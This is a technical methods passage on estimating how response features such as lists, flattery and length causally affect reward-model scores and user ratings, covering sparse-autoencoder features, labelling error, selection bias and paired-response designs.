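- **Judges:** who they are, and whether they rate answers to their own prompts or to prompts assigned to them.
- **Outcome:** the reward score, a rating, or a choice between two responses.
- **Effect:** isolated or bundled, averaged over which responses and, if isolated, with which other characteristics held fixed.

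The type of effect is especially easy to leave vague when the data come from an experiment on whole systems. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of randomly assigning people to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. The experiment directly measures the effect of being assigned to one chatbot rather than the other. This differs from the effect of incivility itself because the chatbots may also differ in how much they say or how well they argue.

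Settling these points in advance also makes it harder to search for a striking result. An analyst with five features, three groups of prompts, two outcomes and two kinds of effect has 60 estimates to choose from. If none of the effects were real, about three would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A complete claim, with invented details, might read: "For English how-to questions on one chat service, numbering the steps of an answer without changing its word count or factual content raises the reward model's score enough to predict that users will choose the numbered version 62% of the time. The users who asked the questions choose it only half the time." Rewriting answers can test the effect on the score, but only choices made by those users can test whether they prefer the numbered version.

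## Measuring the feature

To study the effect of numbered steps, researchers need a rule for deciding which responses have them, and mistakes in applying that rule cause errors in the estimated effect. They can count something in the text, ask a language model to label each response, or read a neural network's activations. Counting is the most reliable method, but it works only for features with a visible form.

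### Counting and labelling

A program can count words or bullet points in millions of responses and return the same answer every time. Researchers still have to define the feature, for example by deciding whether a hyphen at the start of a line is a bullet point or whether computer code counts toward a response's length. Sun and colleagues paired formatted responses with plain versions and used pattern-matching rules to confirm that only one version in each pair contained formatting marks. They then read 50 pairs to check that the content was the same.

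Flattery and vagueness have no such marks, so researchers usually describe the feature to a language model and ask which responses have it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) did this for seven datasets of human preferences. The model compared the two responses in each pair and recorded +1 if the first had more of the feature, −1 if the second did, and 0 if the feature was relevant to neither. This labelling is cheap enough to cover 10,000 pairs per dataset. But a language model may make mistakes, such as treating every polite answer as flattering, so somebody has to label a sample by hand to find out how often it is wrong.

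### Sparse autoencoders

Reading activations can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. A reward model represents each piece of text as a list of perhaps a few thousand activations, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder converts this list, x, into a much longer list, z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from it:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Vz + b

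Training adjusts W, V and b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero; some designs penalize large entries instead. Because few entries can be nonzero for any one text, the reconstruction works best if each entry stands for a pattern that recurs across many texts. These entries are the features. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common.

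A feature's name often describes only loosely what the feature measures. Movva and colleagues trained autoencoders on the differences between paired responses, then had a language model label 300 new pairs using each feature's name. The correlation between these labels and the feature's values averaged 0.33, so the labels accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. Some of the mismatch arises because the labels used a coarse three-point scale. Even so, testing a feature's activation may be rather different from testing the property it is named after.

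Autoencoders also don't transfer perfectly between models. Sun and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the reward models' base language model. These reconstructed the reward models' activations well up to layer 9, but the error grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, probably because reward training had changed those layers more. This mattered little for their study of formatting, because most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3. Studying more abstract features will probably require an autoencoder trained on the reward model itself.

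### SARM and SAFER

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* introduces SARM, a reward model with a built-in autoencoder. Its developers trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using web text, and removed all the later layers. They then used about 80,000 preference pairs to learn each feature's weight in the score. GPT-4o named the features. One feature that GPT-4o linked to ethical considerations has a positive weight, but one of its three example passages is a stock closing line inviting further questions. When the developers increased the weight of a safety-related feature, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed.

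Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, instead examined ordinary reward models, which they had trained on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a reward model's activations and added up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻). Each feature's contrast score was

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

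where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features and prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the top rating.

Two experiments suggest that the reward model relies on these features. Multiplying one feature's activation by five raised the chosen responses' scores by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 in 20 general chat pairs. The researchers also used the 32 features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour. When they reversed the labels on the top 5% of pairs and retrained the smaller reward model, its accuracy on a safety test fell from 92.3% to 71.8%. When they reversed a random 5% instead, accuracy was 92.8%.

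The feature names are less reliable. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as engaging in or promoting harmful content, yet the feature was more active in the chosen responses, which were usually the safer ones. Refusals often mention the harmful content being refused, so the feature may activate on the topic of harm rather than on its promotion.

Neither study collected new human judgements of responses. In the SAFER study, people rated how relevant 500 features were to safety, and their ratings matched GPT-4o's for over 80% of them. That supports using GPT-4o to sort features, but it isn't evidence about whether a feature makes people prefer a response. The only evidence on that in either study is correlation between features and the preference labels in existing datasets.

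### The solution-completeness confound

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) show how easily a feature can appear to mean something it doesn't. To find features of good reasoning, they took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a public collection of solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning. These rewards were not human ratings, but the same mistake could occur with either.

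The researchers ran the solutions through the language model Llama-3.1-8B and trained an autoencoder on its activations. They kept the features that individually distinguished the two groups and used them to plot the solutions on a two-dimensional map, where the groups formed clean clusters. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.79. This separation does not show that the features were features of good reasoning.

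The researchers then tested simpler explanations. With all 16,384 features instead of the selected ones, the silhouette score was 0.005. A basic classifier that used only word and phrase frequencies also separated the groups, with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Using only length, whether the reasoning section was properly closed and whether the final answer was boxed gave an AUC of 0.70. Boxed answers appeared in 99% of high-reward solutions and 69% of low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, respectively. Nagilla and colleagues concluded that the features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

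They also tried an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on ordinary text. None of its features met the selection threshold, and even the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The score of 0.79 was therefore due in large part to training the autoencoder, selecting the features and measuring the separation on the same 2,000 solutions.

The evidence that completeness is the main explanation is weaker than the evidence against good reasoning as the explanation. The AUC of 0.70 had an uncertainty of ±0.20, and the word-frequency classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the cues that mark a finished answer, so the groups must also differ in other ways. Completeness may be a good reason for a higher reward, but a developer who rewarded these features to improve reasoning might only get more boxed answers.

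*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why autoencoders are prone to this. Suppose that texts containing reasoning share one simple cue, such as the word "wait", while the reasoning itself varies along many dimensions. In the paper's simplified model, a penalty of λ on the size of each entry moves every entry towards zero by λ/2 and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. As an invented example, say the cue has size 1 and the varied part also has a total size of about 1, spread over 100 dimensions at roughly 0.1 each. If λ is 0.4, the cue shrinks to 0.8, but about 95% of the other entries become zero.

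They tested this on features that were much more active in reasoning than in other text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. For the features that stayed inactive, a language model wrote further counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but no longer activated the feature. No feature met all the researchers' criteria for tracking reasoning. The same tests would suit reward models. A feature named "expertise" should stay inactive when a researcher adds technical terms to a shopping list, and stay active when a paraphrase removes the jargon from an expert's answer.

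### Random mislabelling

Even when the feature has the right name, some labels will be wrong. Let X be 1 if a response really has the feature, and let X* be 1 if the labeller marks it as having the feature. The labeller's sensitivity, Se, is the share of responses with the feature that it marks correctly, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of responses without the feature that it correctly leaves unmarked. Suppose that a researcher randomizes the feature itself, that the feature changes ratings by β, and that labelling errors are unrelated to anything else that affects the rating. The marked and unmarked responses then differ only in how many of them really have the feature:

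E[Y | X*=1] − E[Y | X*=0] = β × [P(X=1 | X*=1) − P(X=1 | X*=0)]

If the labeller marks the right number of responses overall, its false positives and false negatives are equally numerous. In that case the first probability equals Se and the second equals 1 − Sp, so

labelled contrast = β × (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose half the responses have the feature, and the labeller is right about 90% of those with it and 90% of those without it. The measured effect is then the true effect multiplied by a factor of 0.8, so 0.5 points looks like 0.4. If the share of responses marked, q, differs from the true share, π, the factor must also be multiplied by π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)). This makes a large difference for rare features because false positives can outnumber the real cases. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives the example of a workplace hazard that affects 20% of workers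 and raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the increase appears to be only about 20%.

Random mislabelling instead biases the Wald ratio away from zero. When the instrument changes the true share of responses with the feature, the share labelled as having it changes by only Se + Sp − 1 times as much. This shrinks the denominator, while the numerator doesn't use the labels, so the ratio becomes β / (Se + Sp − 1). Suppose that in the invented rating service, an instruction to flatter the user is added when the coin lands heads. This raises the share of flattering responses from 50% to 80% and the average rating by 0.03, so the true effect is 0.1 points. A labeller with 90% sensitivity and specificity would find a rise from 50% to 74%, and the ratio would be 0.03 / 0.24, or 0.125. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* describes the same reversal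 in epidemiology, where random errors in measuring exposure bias comparisons between individuals towards zero but comparisons between whole groups away from it.

*Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) notes that the Wald ratio calculated from faulty labels is zero exactly when the true effect is zero, so the usual test for any effect remains valid. This assumes that the labeller's error rates don't depend on the instrument's value. A new system prompt that changes the style of every response could easily violate that assumption. If the error rates stay constant, the researcher can estimate Se and Sp from a hand-labelled sample and multiply the Wald ratio by Se + Sp − 1 to correct it.

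### Errors related to the rating

Labelling errors are more dangerous when they depend on how much people liked the response. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flattery has no effect, half of all responses are flattering, and users like half of each kind. The labeller detects 90% of the flattering responses. Among the non-flattering ones, it wrongly marks 30% of those that users liked as flattering, perhaps because they sound warm, but only 10% of those that users disliked. Users then liked about 55% of the responses marked as flattering and 44% of the rest, so flattery seems to help. If the labeller instead made more false positives among disliked responses, flattery would seem to do harm.

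Hiding the ratings from the labeller helps but isn't sufficient, because the labeller still reads the same warm prose that the users liked. A better check is to estimate the labelling error rates separately for highly rated and poorly rated responses. Randomizing the feature doesn't solve the problem either, because errors in the outcome can also depend on the feature. *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* (2022) cites a large review of clinical trials in which knowing who had received the treatment led to larger apparent effects on subjective outcomes. Similarly, raters who guess that a study is about flattery might start marking down flattering responses.

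### Choosing features by their results

An autoencoder may provide thousands of features, and using the same data to pick the best predictors of ratings and estimate their effects tends to overstate those effects, a bias geneticists call the winner's curse. If 1,000 features have no effect and each has an independent estimate with a standard error of 0.05 points, the largest estimate will average about 0.16 points, more than three standard errors above zero, by chance. In new data, the estimate for that same feature would average zero.

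In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses, then built a small reward model from the 128 features with the largest differences in each direction. They measured the model's accuracy on separate data, so the selection did not inflate that result. But the differences used to choose the features probably overstate how strongly each one is associated with preference, especially because some training sets had only about 1,000 pairs.

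Sample splitting prevents this. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends dividing the documents at random, by default into halves. The researcher searches one half freely for features, fixes their definitions, and then uses the other half once to estimate the effects. The paper argues that splitting matters more for text than for most data, because there are so many ways to define a feature and almost any of them is easy to justify afterwards. With responses, it is safer to split by prompt, so that near-copies of one answer don't end up in both halves.

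In Mendelian randomization, researchers more often select variants for their effect on the exposure. Overestimating that effect makes the denominator of the Wald ratio too large and, if the outcome data come from other people, the ratio too small. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse* describes the ideal remedy as using three separate samples, one to choose the variants, one to measure their effect on the exposure and one to measure their effect on the outcome. Where data are scarce, researchers can choose variants in nine tenths of the sample, estimate their effects in the remaining tenth, and repeat this for each tenth. AI researchers will rarely need that compromise for the exposure, because they can generate new responses. For example, if they pick the system prompt that added the most bullet points in a pilot, they can measure its effect again on new responses.

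### Activations that already encode the ratings

Exploring one half of the ratings and testing on the other is not enough when the feature is an activation of a reward model trained on those ratings, because training has already fitted the activations to both halves. The activations may partly encode accidents of that dataset, such as the preferences of a few prolific raters. SARM and SAFER both have this problem. SARM freezes the autoencoder before reward training but continues to train the layers that feed into it. SAFER computes its contrast scores from the datasets used to train the reward model. Training should produce a correlation between a feature and those preferences, so the correlation is not independent evidence that people care about the feature.

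A fair test therefore needs fresh judgements of responses not used in training, collected after the researcher has fixed the definition of the feature. Another option is to find features without using the reward model. Movva and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the output of a general-purpose text model and used people's votes only in the last step. They still caution that features which predict votes may not cause them. In one dataset, people tended to reject responses that emphasized sustainability, apparently because the topic was irrelevant to what they had asked. Fresh judgements don't remove this kind of confounding either, because an activation that mixes length with thoroughness will predict new choices for the same reason it predicted the old ones.

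## Comparing responses the same model could have given to the same prompt

Chatbots usually sample their responses, so for many prompts chance determines whether the user gets a bulleted list or plain paragraphs. The user and the request are the same either way, so generous raters and easy questions can't confound the comparison as they do in comparisons between users. In July 2026, Athey, Imbens and Ji published a design that uses this randomness to estimate a feature's effect on ratings. It needs the usual log of prompts, responses and ratings, plus at least one response per prompt that the model could have given but the user never saw.

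### Experiments of size one

Suppose a service has two candidate responses to a prompt, A(0) and A(1), and shows the user one of them at random. Athey and colleagues call this a micro experiment, or an experiment of size one, because the same pair may never come up for another user. Unlike a drug trial, which gives many people the same pill, this design makes a different comparison for each prompt, so only averages over many comparisons are informative.

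For each prompt the analyst records four things:

- Y, the rating the user gave
- V, the feature of the response that the user saw (1 if it has a list, 0 if not)
- Vᴺ, the same feature of the unshown response
- X, anything known beforehand about the user or the prompt

Write W for which of the two candidates the user saw, and Y(a) for the rating the user would give response a. The design rests on one assumption:

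P(W = 1 | A(0), A(1), Y(A(0)), Y(A(1)), X) = 1/2

In other words, each text has an equal chance of being the one the user sees, even given both texts and what the user would think of each. The assumption doesn't restrict how the two candidates were produced. In Athey and colleagues' running example, a language model writes two pitches for a loan, both tailored to the person who will decide on it. People who like concrete detail get two concrete pitches, so comparing different people would be misleading, but each person's taste is the same whichever pitch they read.

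The effect for one user is Y − Yᴺ, where Yᴺ is the rating that user would have given the unshown response. Averaged over all users this is zero, because a coin decided which response to show. The analyst therefore has to give each pair a direction, with a function h(V, Vᴺ) that changes sign when its two arguments trade places. For a feature that is either present or absent, h can simply be V − Vᴺ. It equals 1 if only the shown response has a list, −1 if only the unshown one does, and 0 if the two are alike. The quantity to estimate, which the paper names the conditional treatment-averaged causal effect, is

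τ(δ) = E[Y − Yᴺ | h(V, Vᴺ) = δ]

Nobody observes Yᴺ, but Athey and colleagues prove that under the assumption

τ(δ) = E[Y | h(V, Vᴺ) = δ] − E[Y | h(V, Vᴺ) = −δ]

To prove the formula, we swap the labels "shown" and "unshown" in every pair of responses. Because the coin is fair, this leaves the joint distribution of ratings and features unchanged. The average of Yᴺ where h(V, Vᴺ) = δ therefore equals the average of Y where h(Vᴺ, V) = δ. Swapping the arguments of h changes its sign, so the second condition is the same as h(V, Vᴺ) = −δ. Substituting the average of Y under this condition for the unobserved average of Yᴺ gives the formula.

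For lists, the formula compares users who saw a list when the model could have given them paragraphs with users who saw paragraphs when it could have given them a list. It doesn't require a record of the confounders or a feature that captures everything that matters about a text. The result combines the effect of the list with the effects of whatever else differs between the list and paragraph responses, so isolating the list's own effect takes further assumptions.

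### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a service logs one alternative response for each of 1,000 prompts, and users either approve or disapprove of the response they see.

| Response the user saw | Unshown response | Prompts | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | No list | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| No list | List | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| List | List | 350 | 280 | 80% |
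| No list | No list | 250 | 120 | 48% |

The first two rows are the discordant pairs, in which one response has a list and the other doesn't. The estimated effect is 62% − 56%, or 6 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or about 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 16 and the data are compatible with no effect at all.

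An analyst who didn't have the unshown responses would compare the 550 users who saw a list with the 450 who didn't. The approval rates were 73% and 52%, a gap of about 22 points with a standard error of only 3. More data of this kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the effect in the discordant pairs.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error has to fall to about 2.1 points (6 / 2.8). That takes about 2,100 discordant pairs. If 40% of pairs are discordant, as here, the service needs about 5,250 rated prompts.

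When the service chooses at random, 59% of users with discordant pairs approve. Given the 6-point difference, always showing the list would raise this to 62%, a gain of 3 points on these prompts and 1.2 points over all 1,000. This assumes the lists are ones the model already writes, not ones forced by an instruction.

To check whether the effect differs across discordant pairs, an analyst can group them by X or by any measure that treats the two responses alike, such as their average length, because the coin can't change these. Grouping them by the length of the shown response is not safe, because the coin determines that length.

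Features that vary by degree, such as length, need more care because the effect of a change can depend on the starting level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going from 100 to 200 words raises any user's approval by 10 points, while going from 500 to 600 raises it by only 2. If experts ask questions that get longer answers, length will seem to matter less to them, even though they have the same preferences as other users. Comparing experts with other users at the same average length removes this false difference.

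### Tied pairs

The last two rows of the table contain tied pairs, in which both responses have a list or neither does. When both have one, the user sees a list whichever way the coin lands, so the coin flip can't show how a list affects that user's approval. Approval was 80% when both responses had lists and 48% when neither did, but the two groups had different prompts. The first group may have asked easier questions, or lists may help them more. Nobody in that group saw a response without a list, so these data can't distinguish the two explanations.

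Keeping the tied pairs in the calculation distorts the estimate. Counting them as zeros in the average shrinks it from 6 points to 2.4, because 60% of the pairs are ties. Athey and colleagues also consider a weighting that counts every tied pair as though the user had seen the response without the feature. In this example, that weighting would give an effect of about −78 points.

Dropping pairs in which both responses contain a list, or neither does, narrows the claim to prompts for which both kinds of response had a real chance of occurring, a condition called overlap. If the model writes a list for some prompt with probability q, the chance that exactly one of two independent responses contains a list is 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q is 0.5 but only 9.5% when q is 0.95. The estimate therefore mostly reflects prompts that the model sometimes answers with a list and sometimes without. Recipe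 requests, for example, contribute little to it if the model nearly always answers them with a list.

Ties may be very common for some features. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sampled repeated responses from each model to open-ended prompts, using high-randomness settings. In 79% of the sets, the responses' average similarity exceeded 0.8, where 1 means that a program comparing their meanings finds no difference. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found nearly the same average, 0.805, across 15 models and 12 topics. But responses with the same content can still differ in layout, so pairs may be discordant more often on whether they use lists than on what advice they give. The later paper also found that simple prompt changes substantially altered diversity. A service could get more discordant pairs by asking the model for variety, though the result would then apply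 to responses written under that instruction.

A better remedy is to log several alternatives, because generating a response costs far less than getting a rating. Each alternative forms its own pair with the shown response. If the model writes a list 80% of the time for a prompt, one alternative gives a discordant pair 32% of the time, while three alternatives give at least one 59% of the time. Suppose three of the four responses have lists. The user sees a list three times out of four, which makes one discordant pair, and the plain response one time out of four, which makes three. Counting every discordant pair separately therefore gives, on average, as many pairs where the user saw the list as pairs where the user saw the plain response. But all the pairs from one prompt share a single rating, so they must count as one observation in the standard error.

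### Unequal chances

The analyst needs weights only if one response in a pair was more likely to be shown than the other. That depends on how the pair was formed.

Suppose that, for a given prompt, a model writes a list with probability q, and that the unshown response is a second, independent draw from the same model with the same prompt and settings. The probability that only the shown response has a list is q(1 − q), which is also the probability that only the unshown response has one. The list is therefore in the shown response in half of the discordant pairs, even if q is 0.9, so the plain subtraction in the worked example is correct. If the model usually writes lists, discordant pairs are just less common.

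This is a special case of a more general rule. If the shown response comes from a distribution p and the alternative independently from a distribution r, and the two texts turn out to be a and b in some order, then

P(the user saw a) = p(a)r(b) / (p(a)r(b) + p(b)r(a))

This is one half when r equals p. If the source of the alternative was instead equally likely to supply either text, it is p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). An analyst can calculate that from the probabilities that some AI companies return with each piece of generated text.

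Unequal chances also arise when a service fixes the pair first and then favours one side. Suppose that it stores two responses and a ranking program shows the one with the list with probability s = 0.8. Each rating then has to count in inverse proportion to the chance of getting it. The analyst averages Y/s over users who saw the list and −Y/(1 − s) over users who saw the other response:

s × E[Y(list)] / s − (1 − s) × E[Y(no list)] / (1 − s) = E[Y(list)] − E[Y(no list)]

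This method divides each rating by the probability of the response the user saw. Athey and colleagues' general formula does this for responses with the feature, but for responses without it, the formula divides by one minus that probability. The formula works if P means the chance of showing the response with the feature, but the paper defines P as the probability of the response received. With s = 0.8 and the worked example's approval rates of 62% and 56%, following the definition literally gives 0.62 − 0.2 × 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.48, an effect of 48 points instead of 6.

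### Replaying the model

Few services record these probabilities, so Athey and colleagues propose estimating them by running the system again on the logged prompt and counting how often the feature appears. Their replay formula divides each rating by the estimated probability of the kind of response the user saw. This agrees with the derivation above for a fixed pair if the replay repeats the step that chose between the two stored responses.

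Running the language model again is a different matter, because that estimates q. When the alternative was a fresh draw, the list was the shown response in half of the discordant pairs whatever q is. Dropping the ties and also dividing by q corrects for an imbalance that doesn't exist. For prompts with q = 0.8 and the same approval rates, the result would be

½ × 0.62 / 0.8 − ½ × 0.56 / 0.2 ≈ −1.01

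or a loss of 101 points, when the true effect is a gain of 6 and approval rates cannot differ by more than 100.

Replay frequencies do have a use if the analyst keeps every prompt, tied or not, and ignores the logged alternative. The user then sees a list with probability q, and dividing by q or 1 − q is right. The result gives every prompt equal weight, where discordant pairs favour prompts with q near one half. The three cases need different treatment:

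| How the data arose | Prompts to use | Chance that the user saw the list | Divide the rating by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown and unshown responses are independent draws from the same model | Discordant pairs | 1/2 | 1/2, which amounts to comparing averages |
| The service fixed a pair, then showed the list with probability s | Discordant pairs | s | s if the user saw the list, otherwise 1 − s |
| The analyst uses only the shown response, and the model writes a list with probability q | All prompts with overlap | q | q if the user saw a list, otherwise 1 − q |

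Dividing by a small probability lets a few ratings dominate the estimate. If the model writes a list only 2% of the time and a user gets one, that user's rating counts 50 times. The usual solution is trimming, which keeps only prompts with q between κ and 1 − κ, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Athey and colleagues compare the excluded prompts to ties, since the model almost always gives those prompts the same kind of response. Trimming also changes the population that the estimate covers, so an analyst should report how many prompts were removed and what they were about.

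Estimating the probabilities also introduces bias. Let P be the chance of the kind of response the user saw. An estimate of P from M replays is right on average, but its reciprocal is too high on average, by a proportion of roughly (1 − P) / (MP). With P = 0.1, getting this bias below 5% takes about 180 replays per prompt.

Inverse sampling avoids the bias by letting the number of replays vary. The analyst picks a number r, such as 5, and runs the model until r responses match the shown one on the feature. If that takes T replays, the weight is T/r, whose average is exactly 1/P. For example, if the user saw a list and the fifth list turns up on the twelfth replay, the weight is 12/5, or 2.4. The true value is 2.5 if q is 0.4. The extra noise multiplies the average squared weight by 1 + (1 − P)/r, which is 1.1 for P = 0.5 and r = 5. Athey and colleagues suggest an r between five and ten. As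 in trimming, the analyst has to drop prompts that reach a limit on replays before producing r matches, because guessing their weights would bring the bias back.

Replaying a prompt can also supply an alternative response that the service never logged, which then forms a discordant or tied pair as usual. The replay has to use the model, system prompt and sampling settings that were in use when the user wrote. Researchers can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but companies retire older versions of other models, and researchers can then make only looser comparisons between similar prompts.

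### Checking the pairs

If the alternatives are independent draws from the same model, the shown response should have the feature in about half of the discordant pairs. In the invented service the split is exactly even, with 200 pairs each way. The split would be uneven if the model wrote lists half the time when users saw it, but had been updated to write them 30% of the time by the time the analyst drew the alternatives. Only the shown response would have a list in 35% of all pairs (0.5 × 0.7), and only the alternative would in 15% (0.5 × 0.3), so the shown response would have the list in 70% of discordant pairs. With 400 discordant pairs, the share has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a 20-point departure from half would be obvious.

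Passing this check isn't sufficient. Some systems write several drafts and show the one that a reward model scores highest. Lists might be chosen half the time, but users would see a response with or without a list only when that draft had scored highest, so the comparison would mix the effect of lists with whatever else led to the choice. Responses from a "regenerate" button are no better, because the second exists only if the user disliked the first, which makes the pair itself a result of the rating. An analyst has to find out how the service chose what to show, since this can't be inferred from the features alone.

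Athey and colleagues offer a calibration check for replays. Among prompts where 70% of replays contain a list, about 70% of the responses that users saw should contain one too. Regressing whether the shown response has the feature on the feature's frequency in the replays should give an intercept of zero and a slope of one. This holds only with many replays per prompt, because chance errors in the frequencies pull the slope toward zero. In the invented data, treating the single alternative as a replay gives a slope of about 0.19, even though nothing is wrong with the replays. Twenty replays would give about 0.83 and a hundred about 0.96.

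They also describe a placebo test. An unshown response cannot affect a rating, so if its features predict the rating after accounting for the features of the shown response, then prompts that tend to get the feature differ in other ways. Among the invented users who saw a list, 80% approved if the alternative also had one and 62% if it did not. Among those who saw no list, 56% approved if the alternative had one and 48% if it did not. The 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the 8-point gap could be. A failed placebo test undermines the naive comparison of 22 points, but not the comparison within discordant pairs, where confounding between prompts is expected and causes no bias.

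The test can also show why adjusting for known characteristics isn't enough. In Athey and colleagues' linear example, the error in the naive estimate is the product of how strongly the system matches the feature to people's tastes and how strongly those tastes affect the outcome. Controlling for recorded tastes removes their part of the error, but any unrecorded trait that influences both the feature and the outcome still biases the estimate, and the unshown response still predicts the outcome.

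Most chatbot users never rate anything, and the missing ratings can bias the comparison even when the response shown was chosen at random. If flattery makes satisfied users more likely to press the approval button, the people who rate flattering responses will differ from those who rate plain ones. The analyst should therefore check whether users rated both sides of the discordant pairs equally often before comparing the ratings themselves.

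### Preference data with both responses shown

Most reward models are trained on side-by-side comparisons, in which the same judge sees both responses to the same prompt, so there is no need to choose at random which response to show. The judge's choice in each discordant pair shows whether they preferred the response with the feature. For example, if judges chose the response with the list in 230 of 400 discordant pairs (57.5%), the standard error would be 2.5 points. The position of the responses on the screen still has to be random, in case judges favour one side.

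The reward model can score the same 400 pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula converts each difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person chooses the response with the list, and the average of these probabilities can be compared with the 57.5%. If the average is 70%, the reward model overvalues the responses with lists, though not necessarily because of the lists. But an average of 57.5% wouldn't show that people care about lists, because both numbers also reflect other differences that accompany lists.

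Pairs from two different models make this worse. If the more capable model also writes more lists, the response with the list will usually have better content. Pairs from one model still differ in many features, but only in ways that vary between that model's own responses.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides public data that includes pairs of responses from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. In the opening turn of each conversation, participants rated responses from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and in every later turn the participant rated two responses sampled from it. The dataset has 27,172 turns in 8,011 conversations, so about 19,000 turns have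 two responses from the same model.

These pairs have drawbacks for studying features. Kirk and colleagues report that the two responses are more alike in style and content than responses from different models, and that their ratings differ less. They also instructed the models to stay within 50 words, partly to prevent length from confounding preferences, so the responses vary little in length and probably contain few lists. Because participants continued with the model they liked best, the pairs also come from conversations that had started fairly well, which affects which conversations the result describes but doesn't bias the comparison within a pair.

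When two responses from a later turn are compared, both follow the same conversation, so the comparison estimates the effect of changing one message while the history stays fixed. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* calls this a message effect. Flattering the user in every message could have a quite different effect, since a compliment that pleases once may annoy by the tenth time. If the outcome is a rating of the whole conversation, the message effect also includes any influence on the rating through what the user writes next.

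Seeing two responses together also changes how people judge them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses shown alone and for responses shown in pairs, and converted both into rankings. The two methods were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they have something to compare a response with, though some of the inconsistency is probably noise in the ratings. For example, people may notice that a response uses a list only when they see it beside plain paragraphs. A reward model trained on side-by-side choices might therefore predict those choices well but still misjudge what satisfies a chatbot's users, who usually see only one response.

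Simulated judges would make all these designs much cheaper, but so far they are a poor substitute for people. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the PRISM participants back to compare four models, and had GPT-4o play each participant in the same experiment. Overall, the simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the participants did. But on individual judgements, which estimates from discordant pairs depend on, they agreed with people far less than people agreed with themselves, and they had stronger position biases.

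### Sibling studies

Comparing two responses to one prompt closely resembles comparing siblings. *Mendelian Randomization analysis of the causal effect of adiposity on hospital costs* quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1951 that the genotypes possible from one mating "have been beautifully randomised by the meiotic process". Comparisons between families lack this randomisation, because parents affect both the variants a child can inherit and the home the child grows up in. Similarly, a prompt affects both the chance that a response contains a list and how easily the user is pleased.

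Brumpton, Sanderson and colleagues measured how much this matters in 61,008 siblings from Norway and the United Kingdom (*Avoiding dynastic, assortative mating, and population stratification biases in Mendelian randomization*, 2020). When they analysed the data as if everyone were unrelated, 10 cm of extra height appeared to cause 0.17 more years of education. Comparing siblings reduced the estimate to 0.002 years, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.13. A further sample of more than 220,000 siblings gave an estimate of zero, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.02. Being taller therefore doesn't seem to keep people in school longer, and the original association may have arisen because taller parents have more money or education to pass on.

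Other findings persisted under the same method. Each additional unit of body mass index raised the risk of diabetes by 0.82 percentage points in the ordinary analysis and by 1.01 points among siblings. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, studied about 178,000 siblings and found that associations between genetic variants and education shrank by 47% within families and those for height by 10%, while those for body mass index and LDL cholesterol changed little. Estimates for features of responses will probably also shrink by different amounts. Those for lists should shrink a lot, because the prompt largely determines whether a list is suitable, and those for opening phrases should shrink less.

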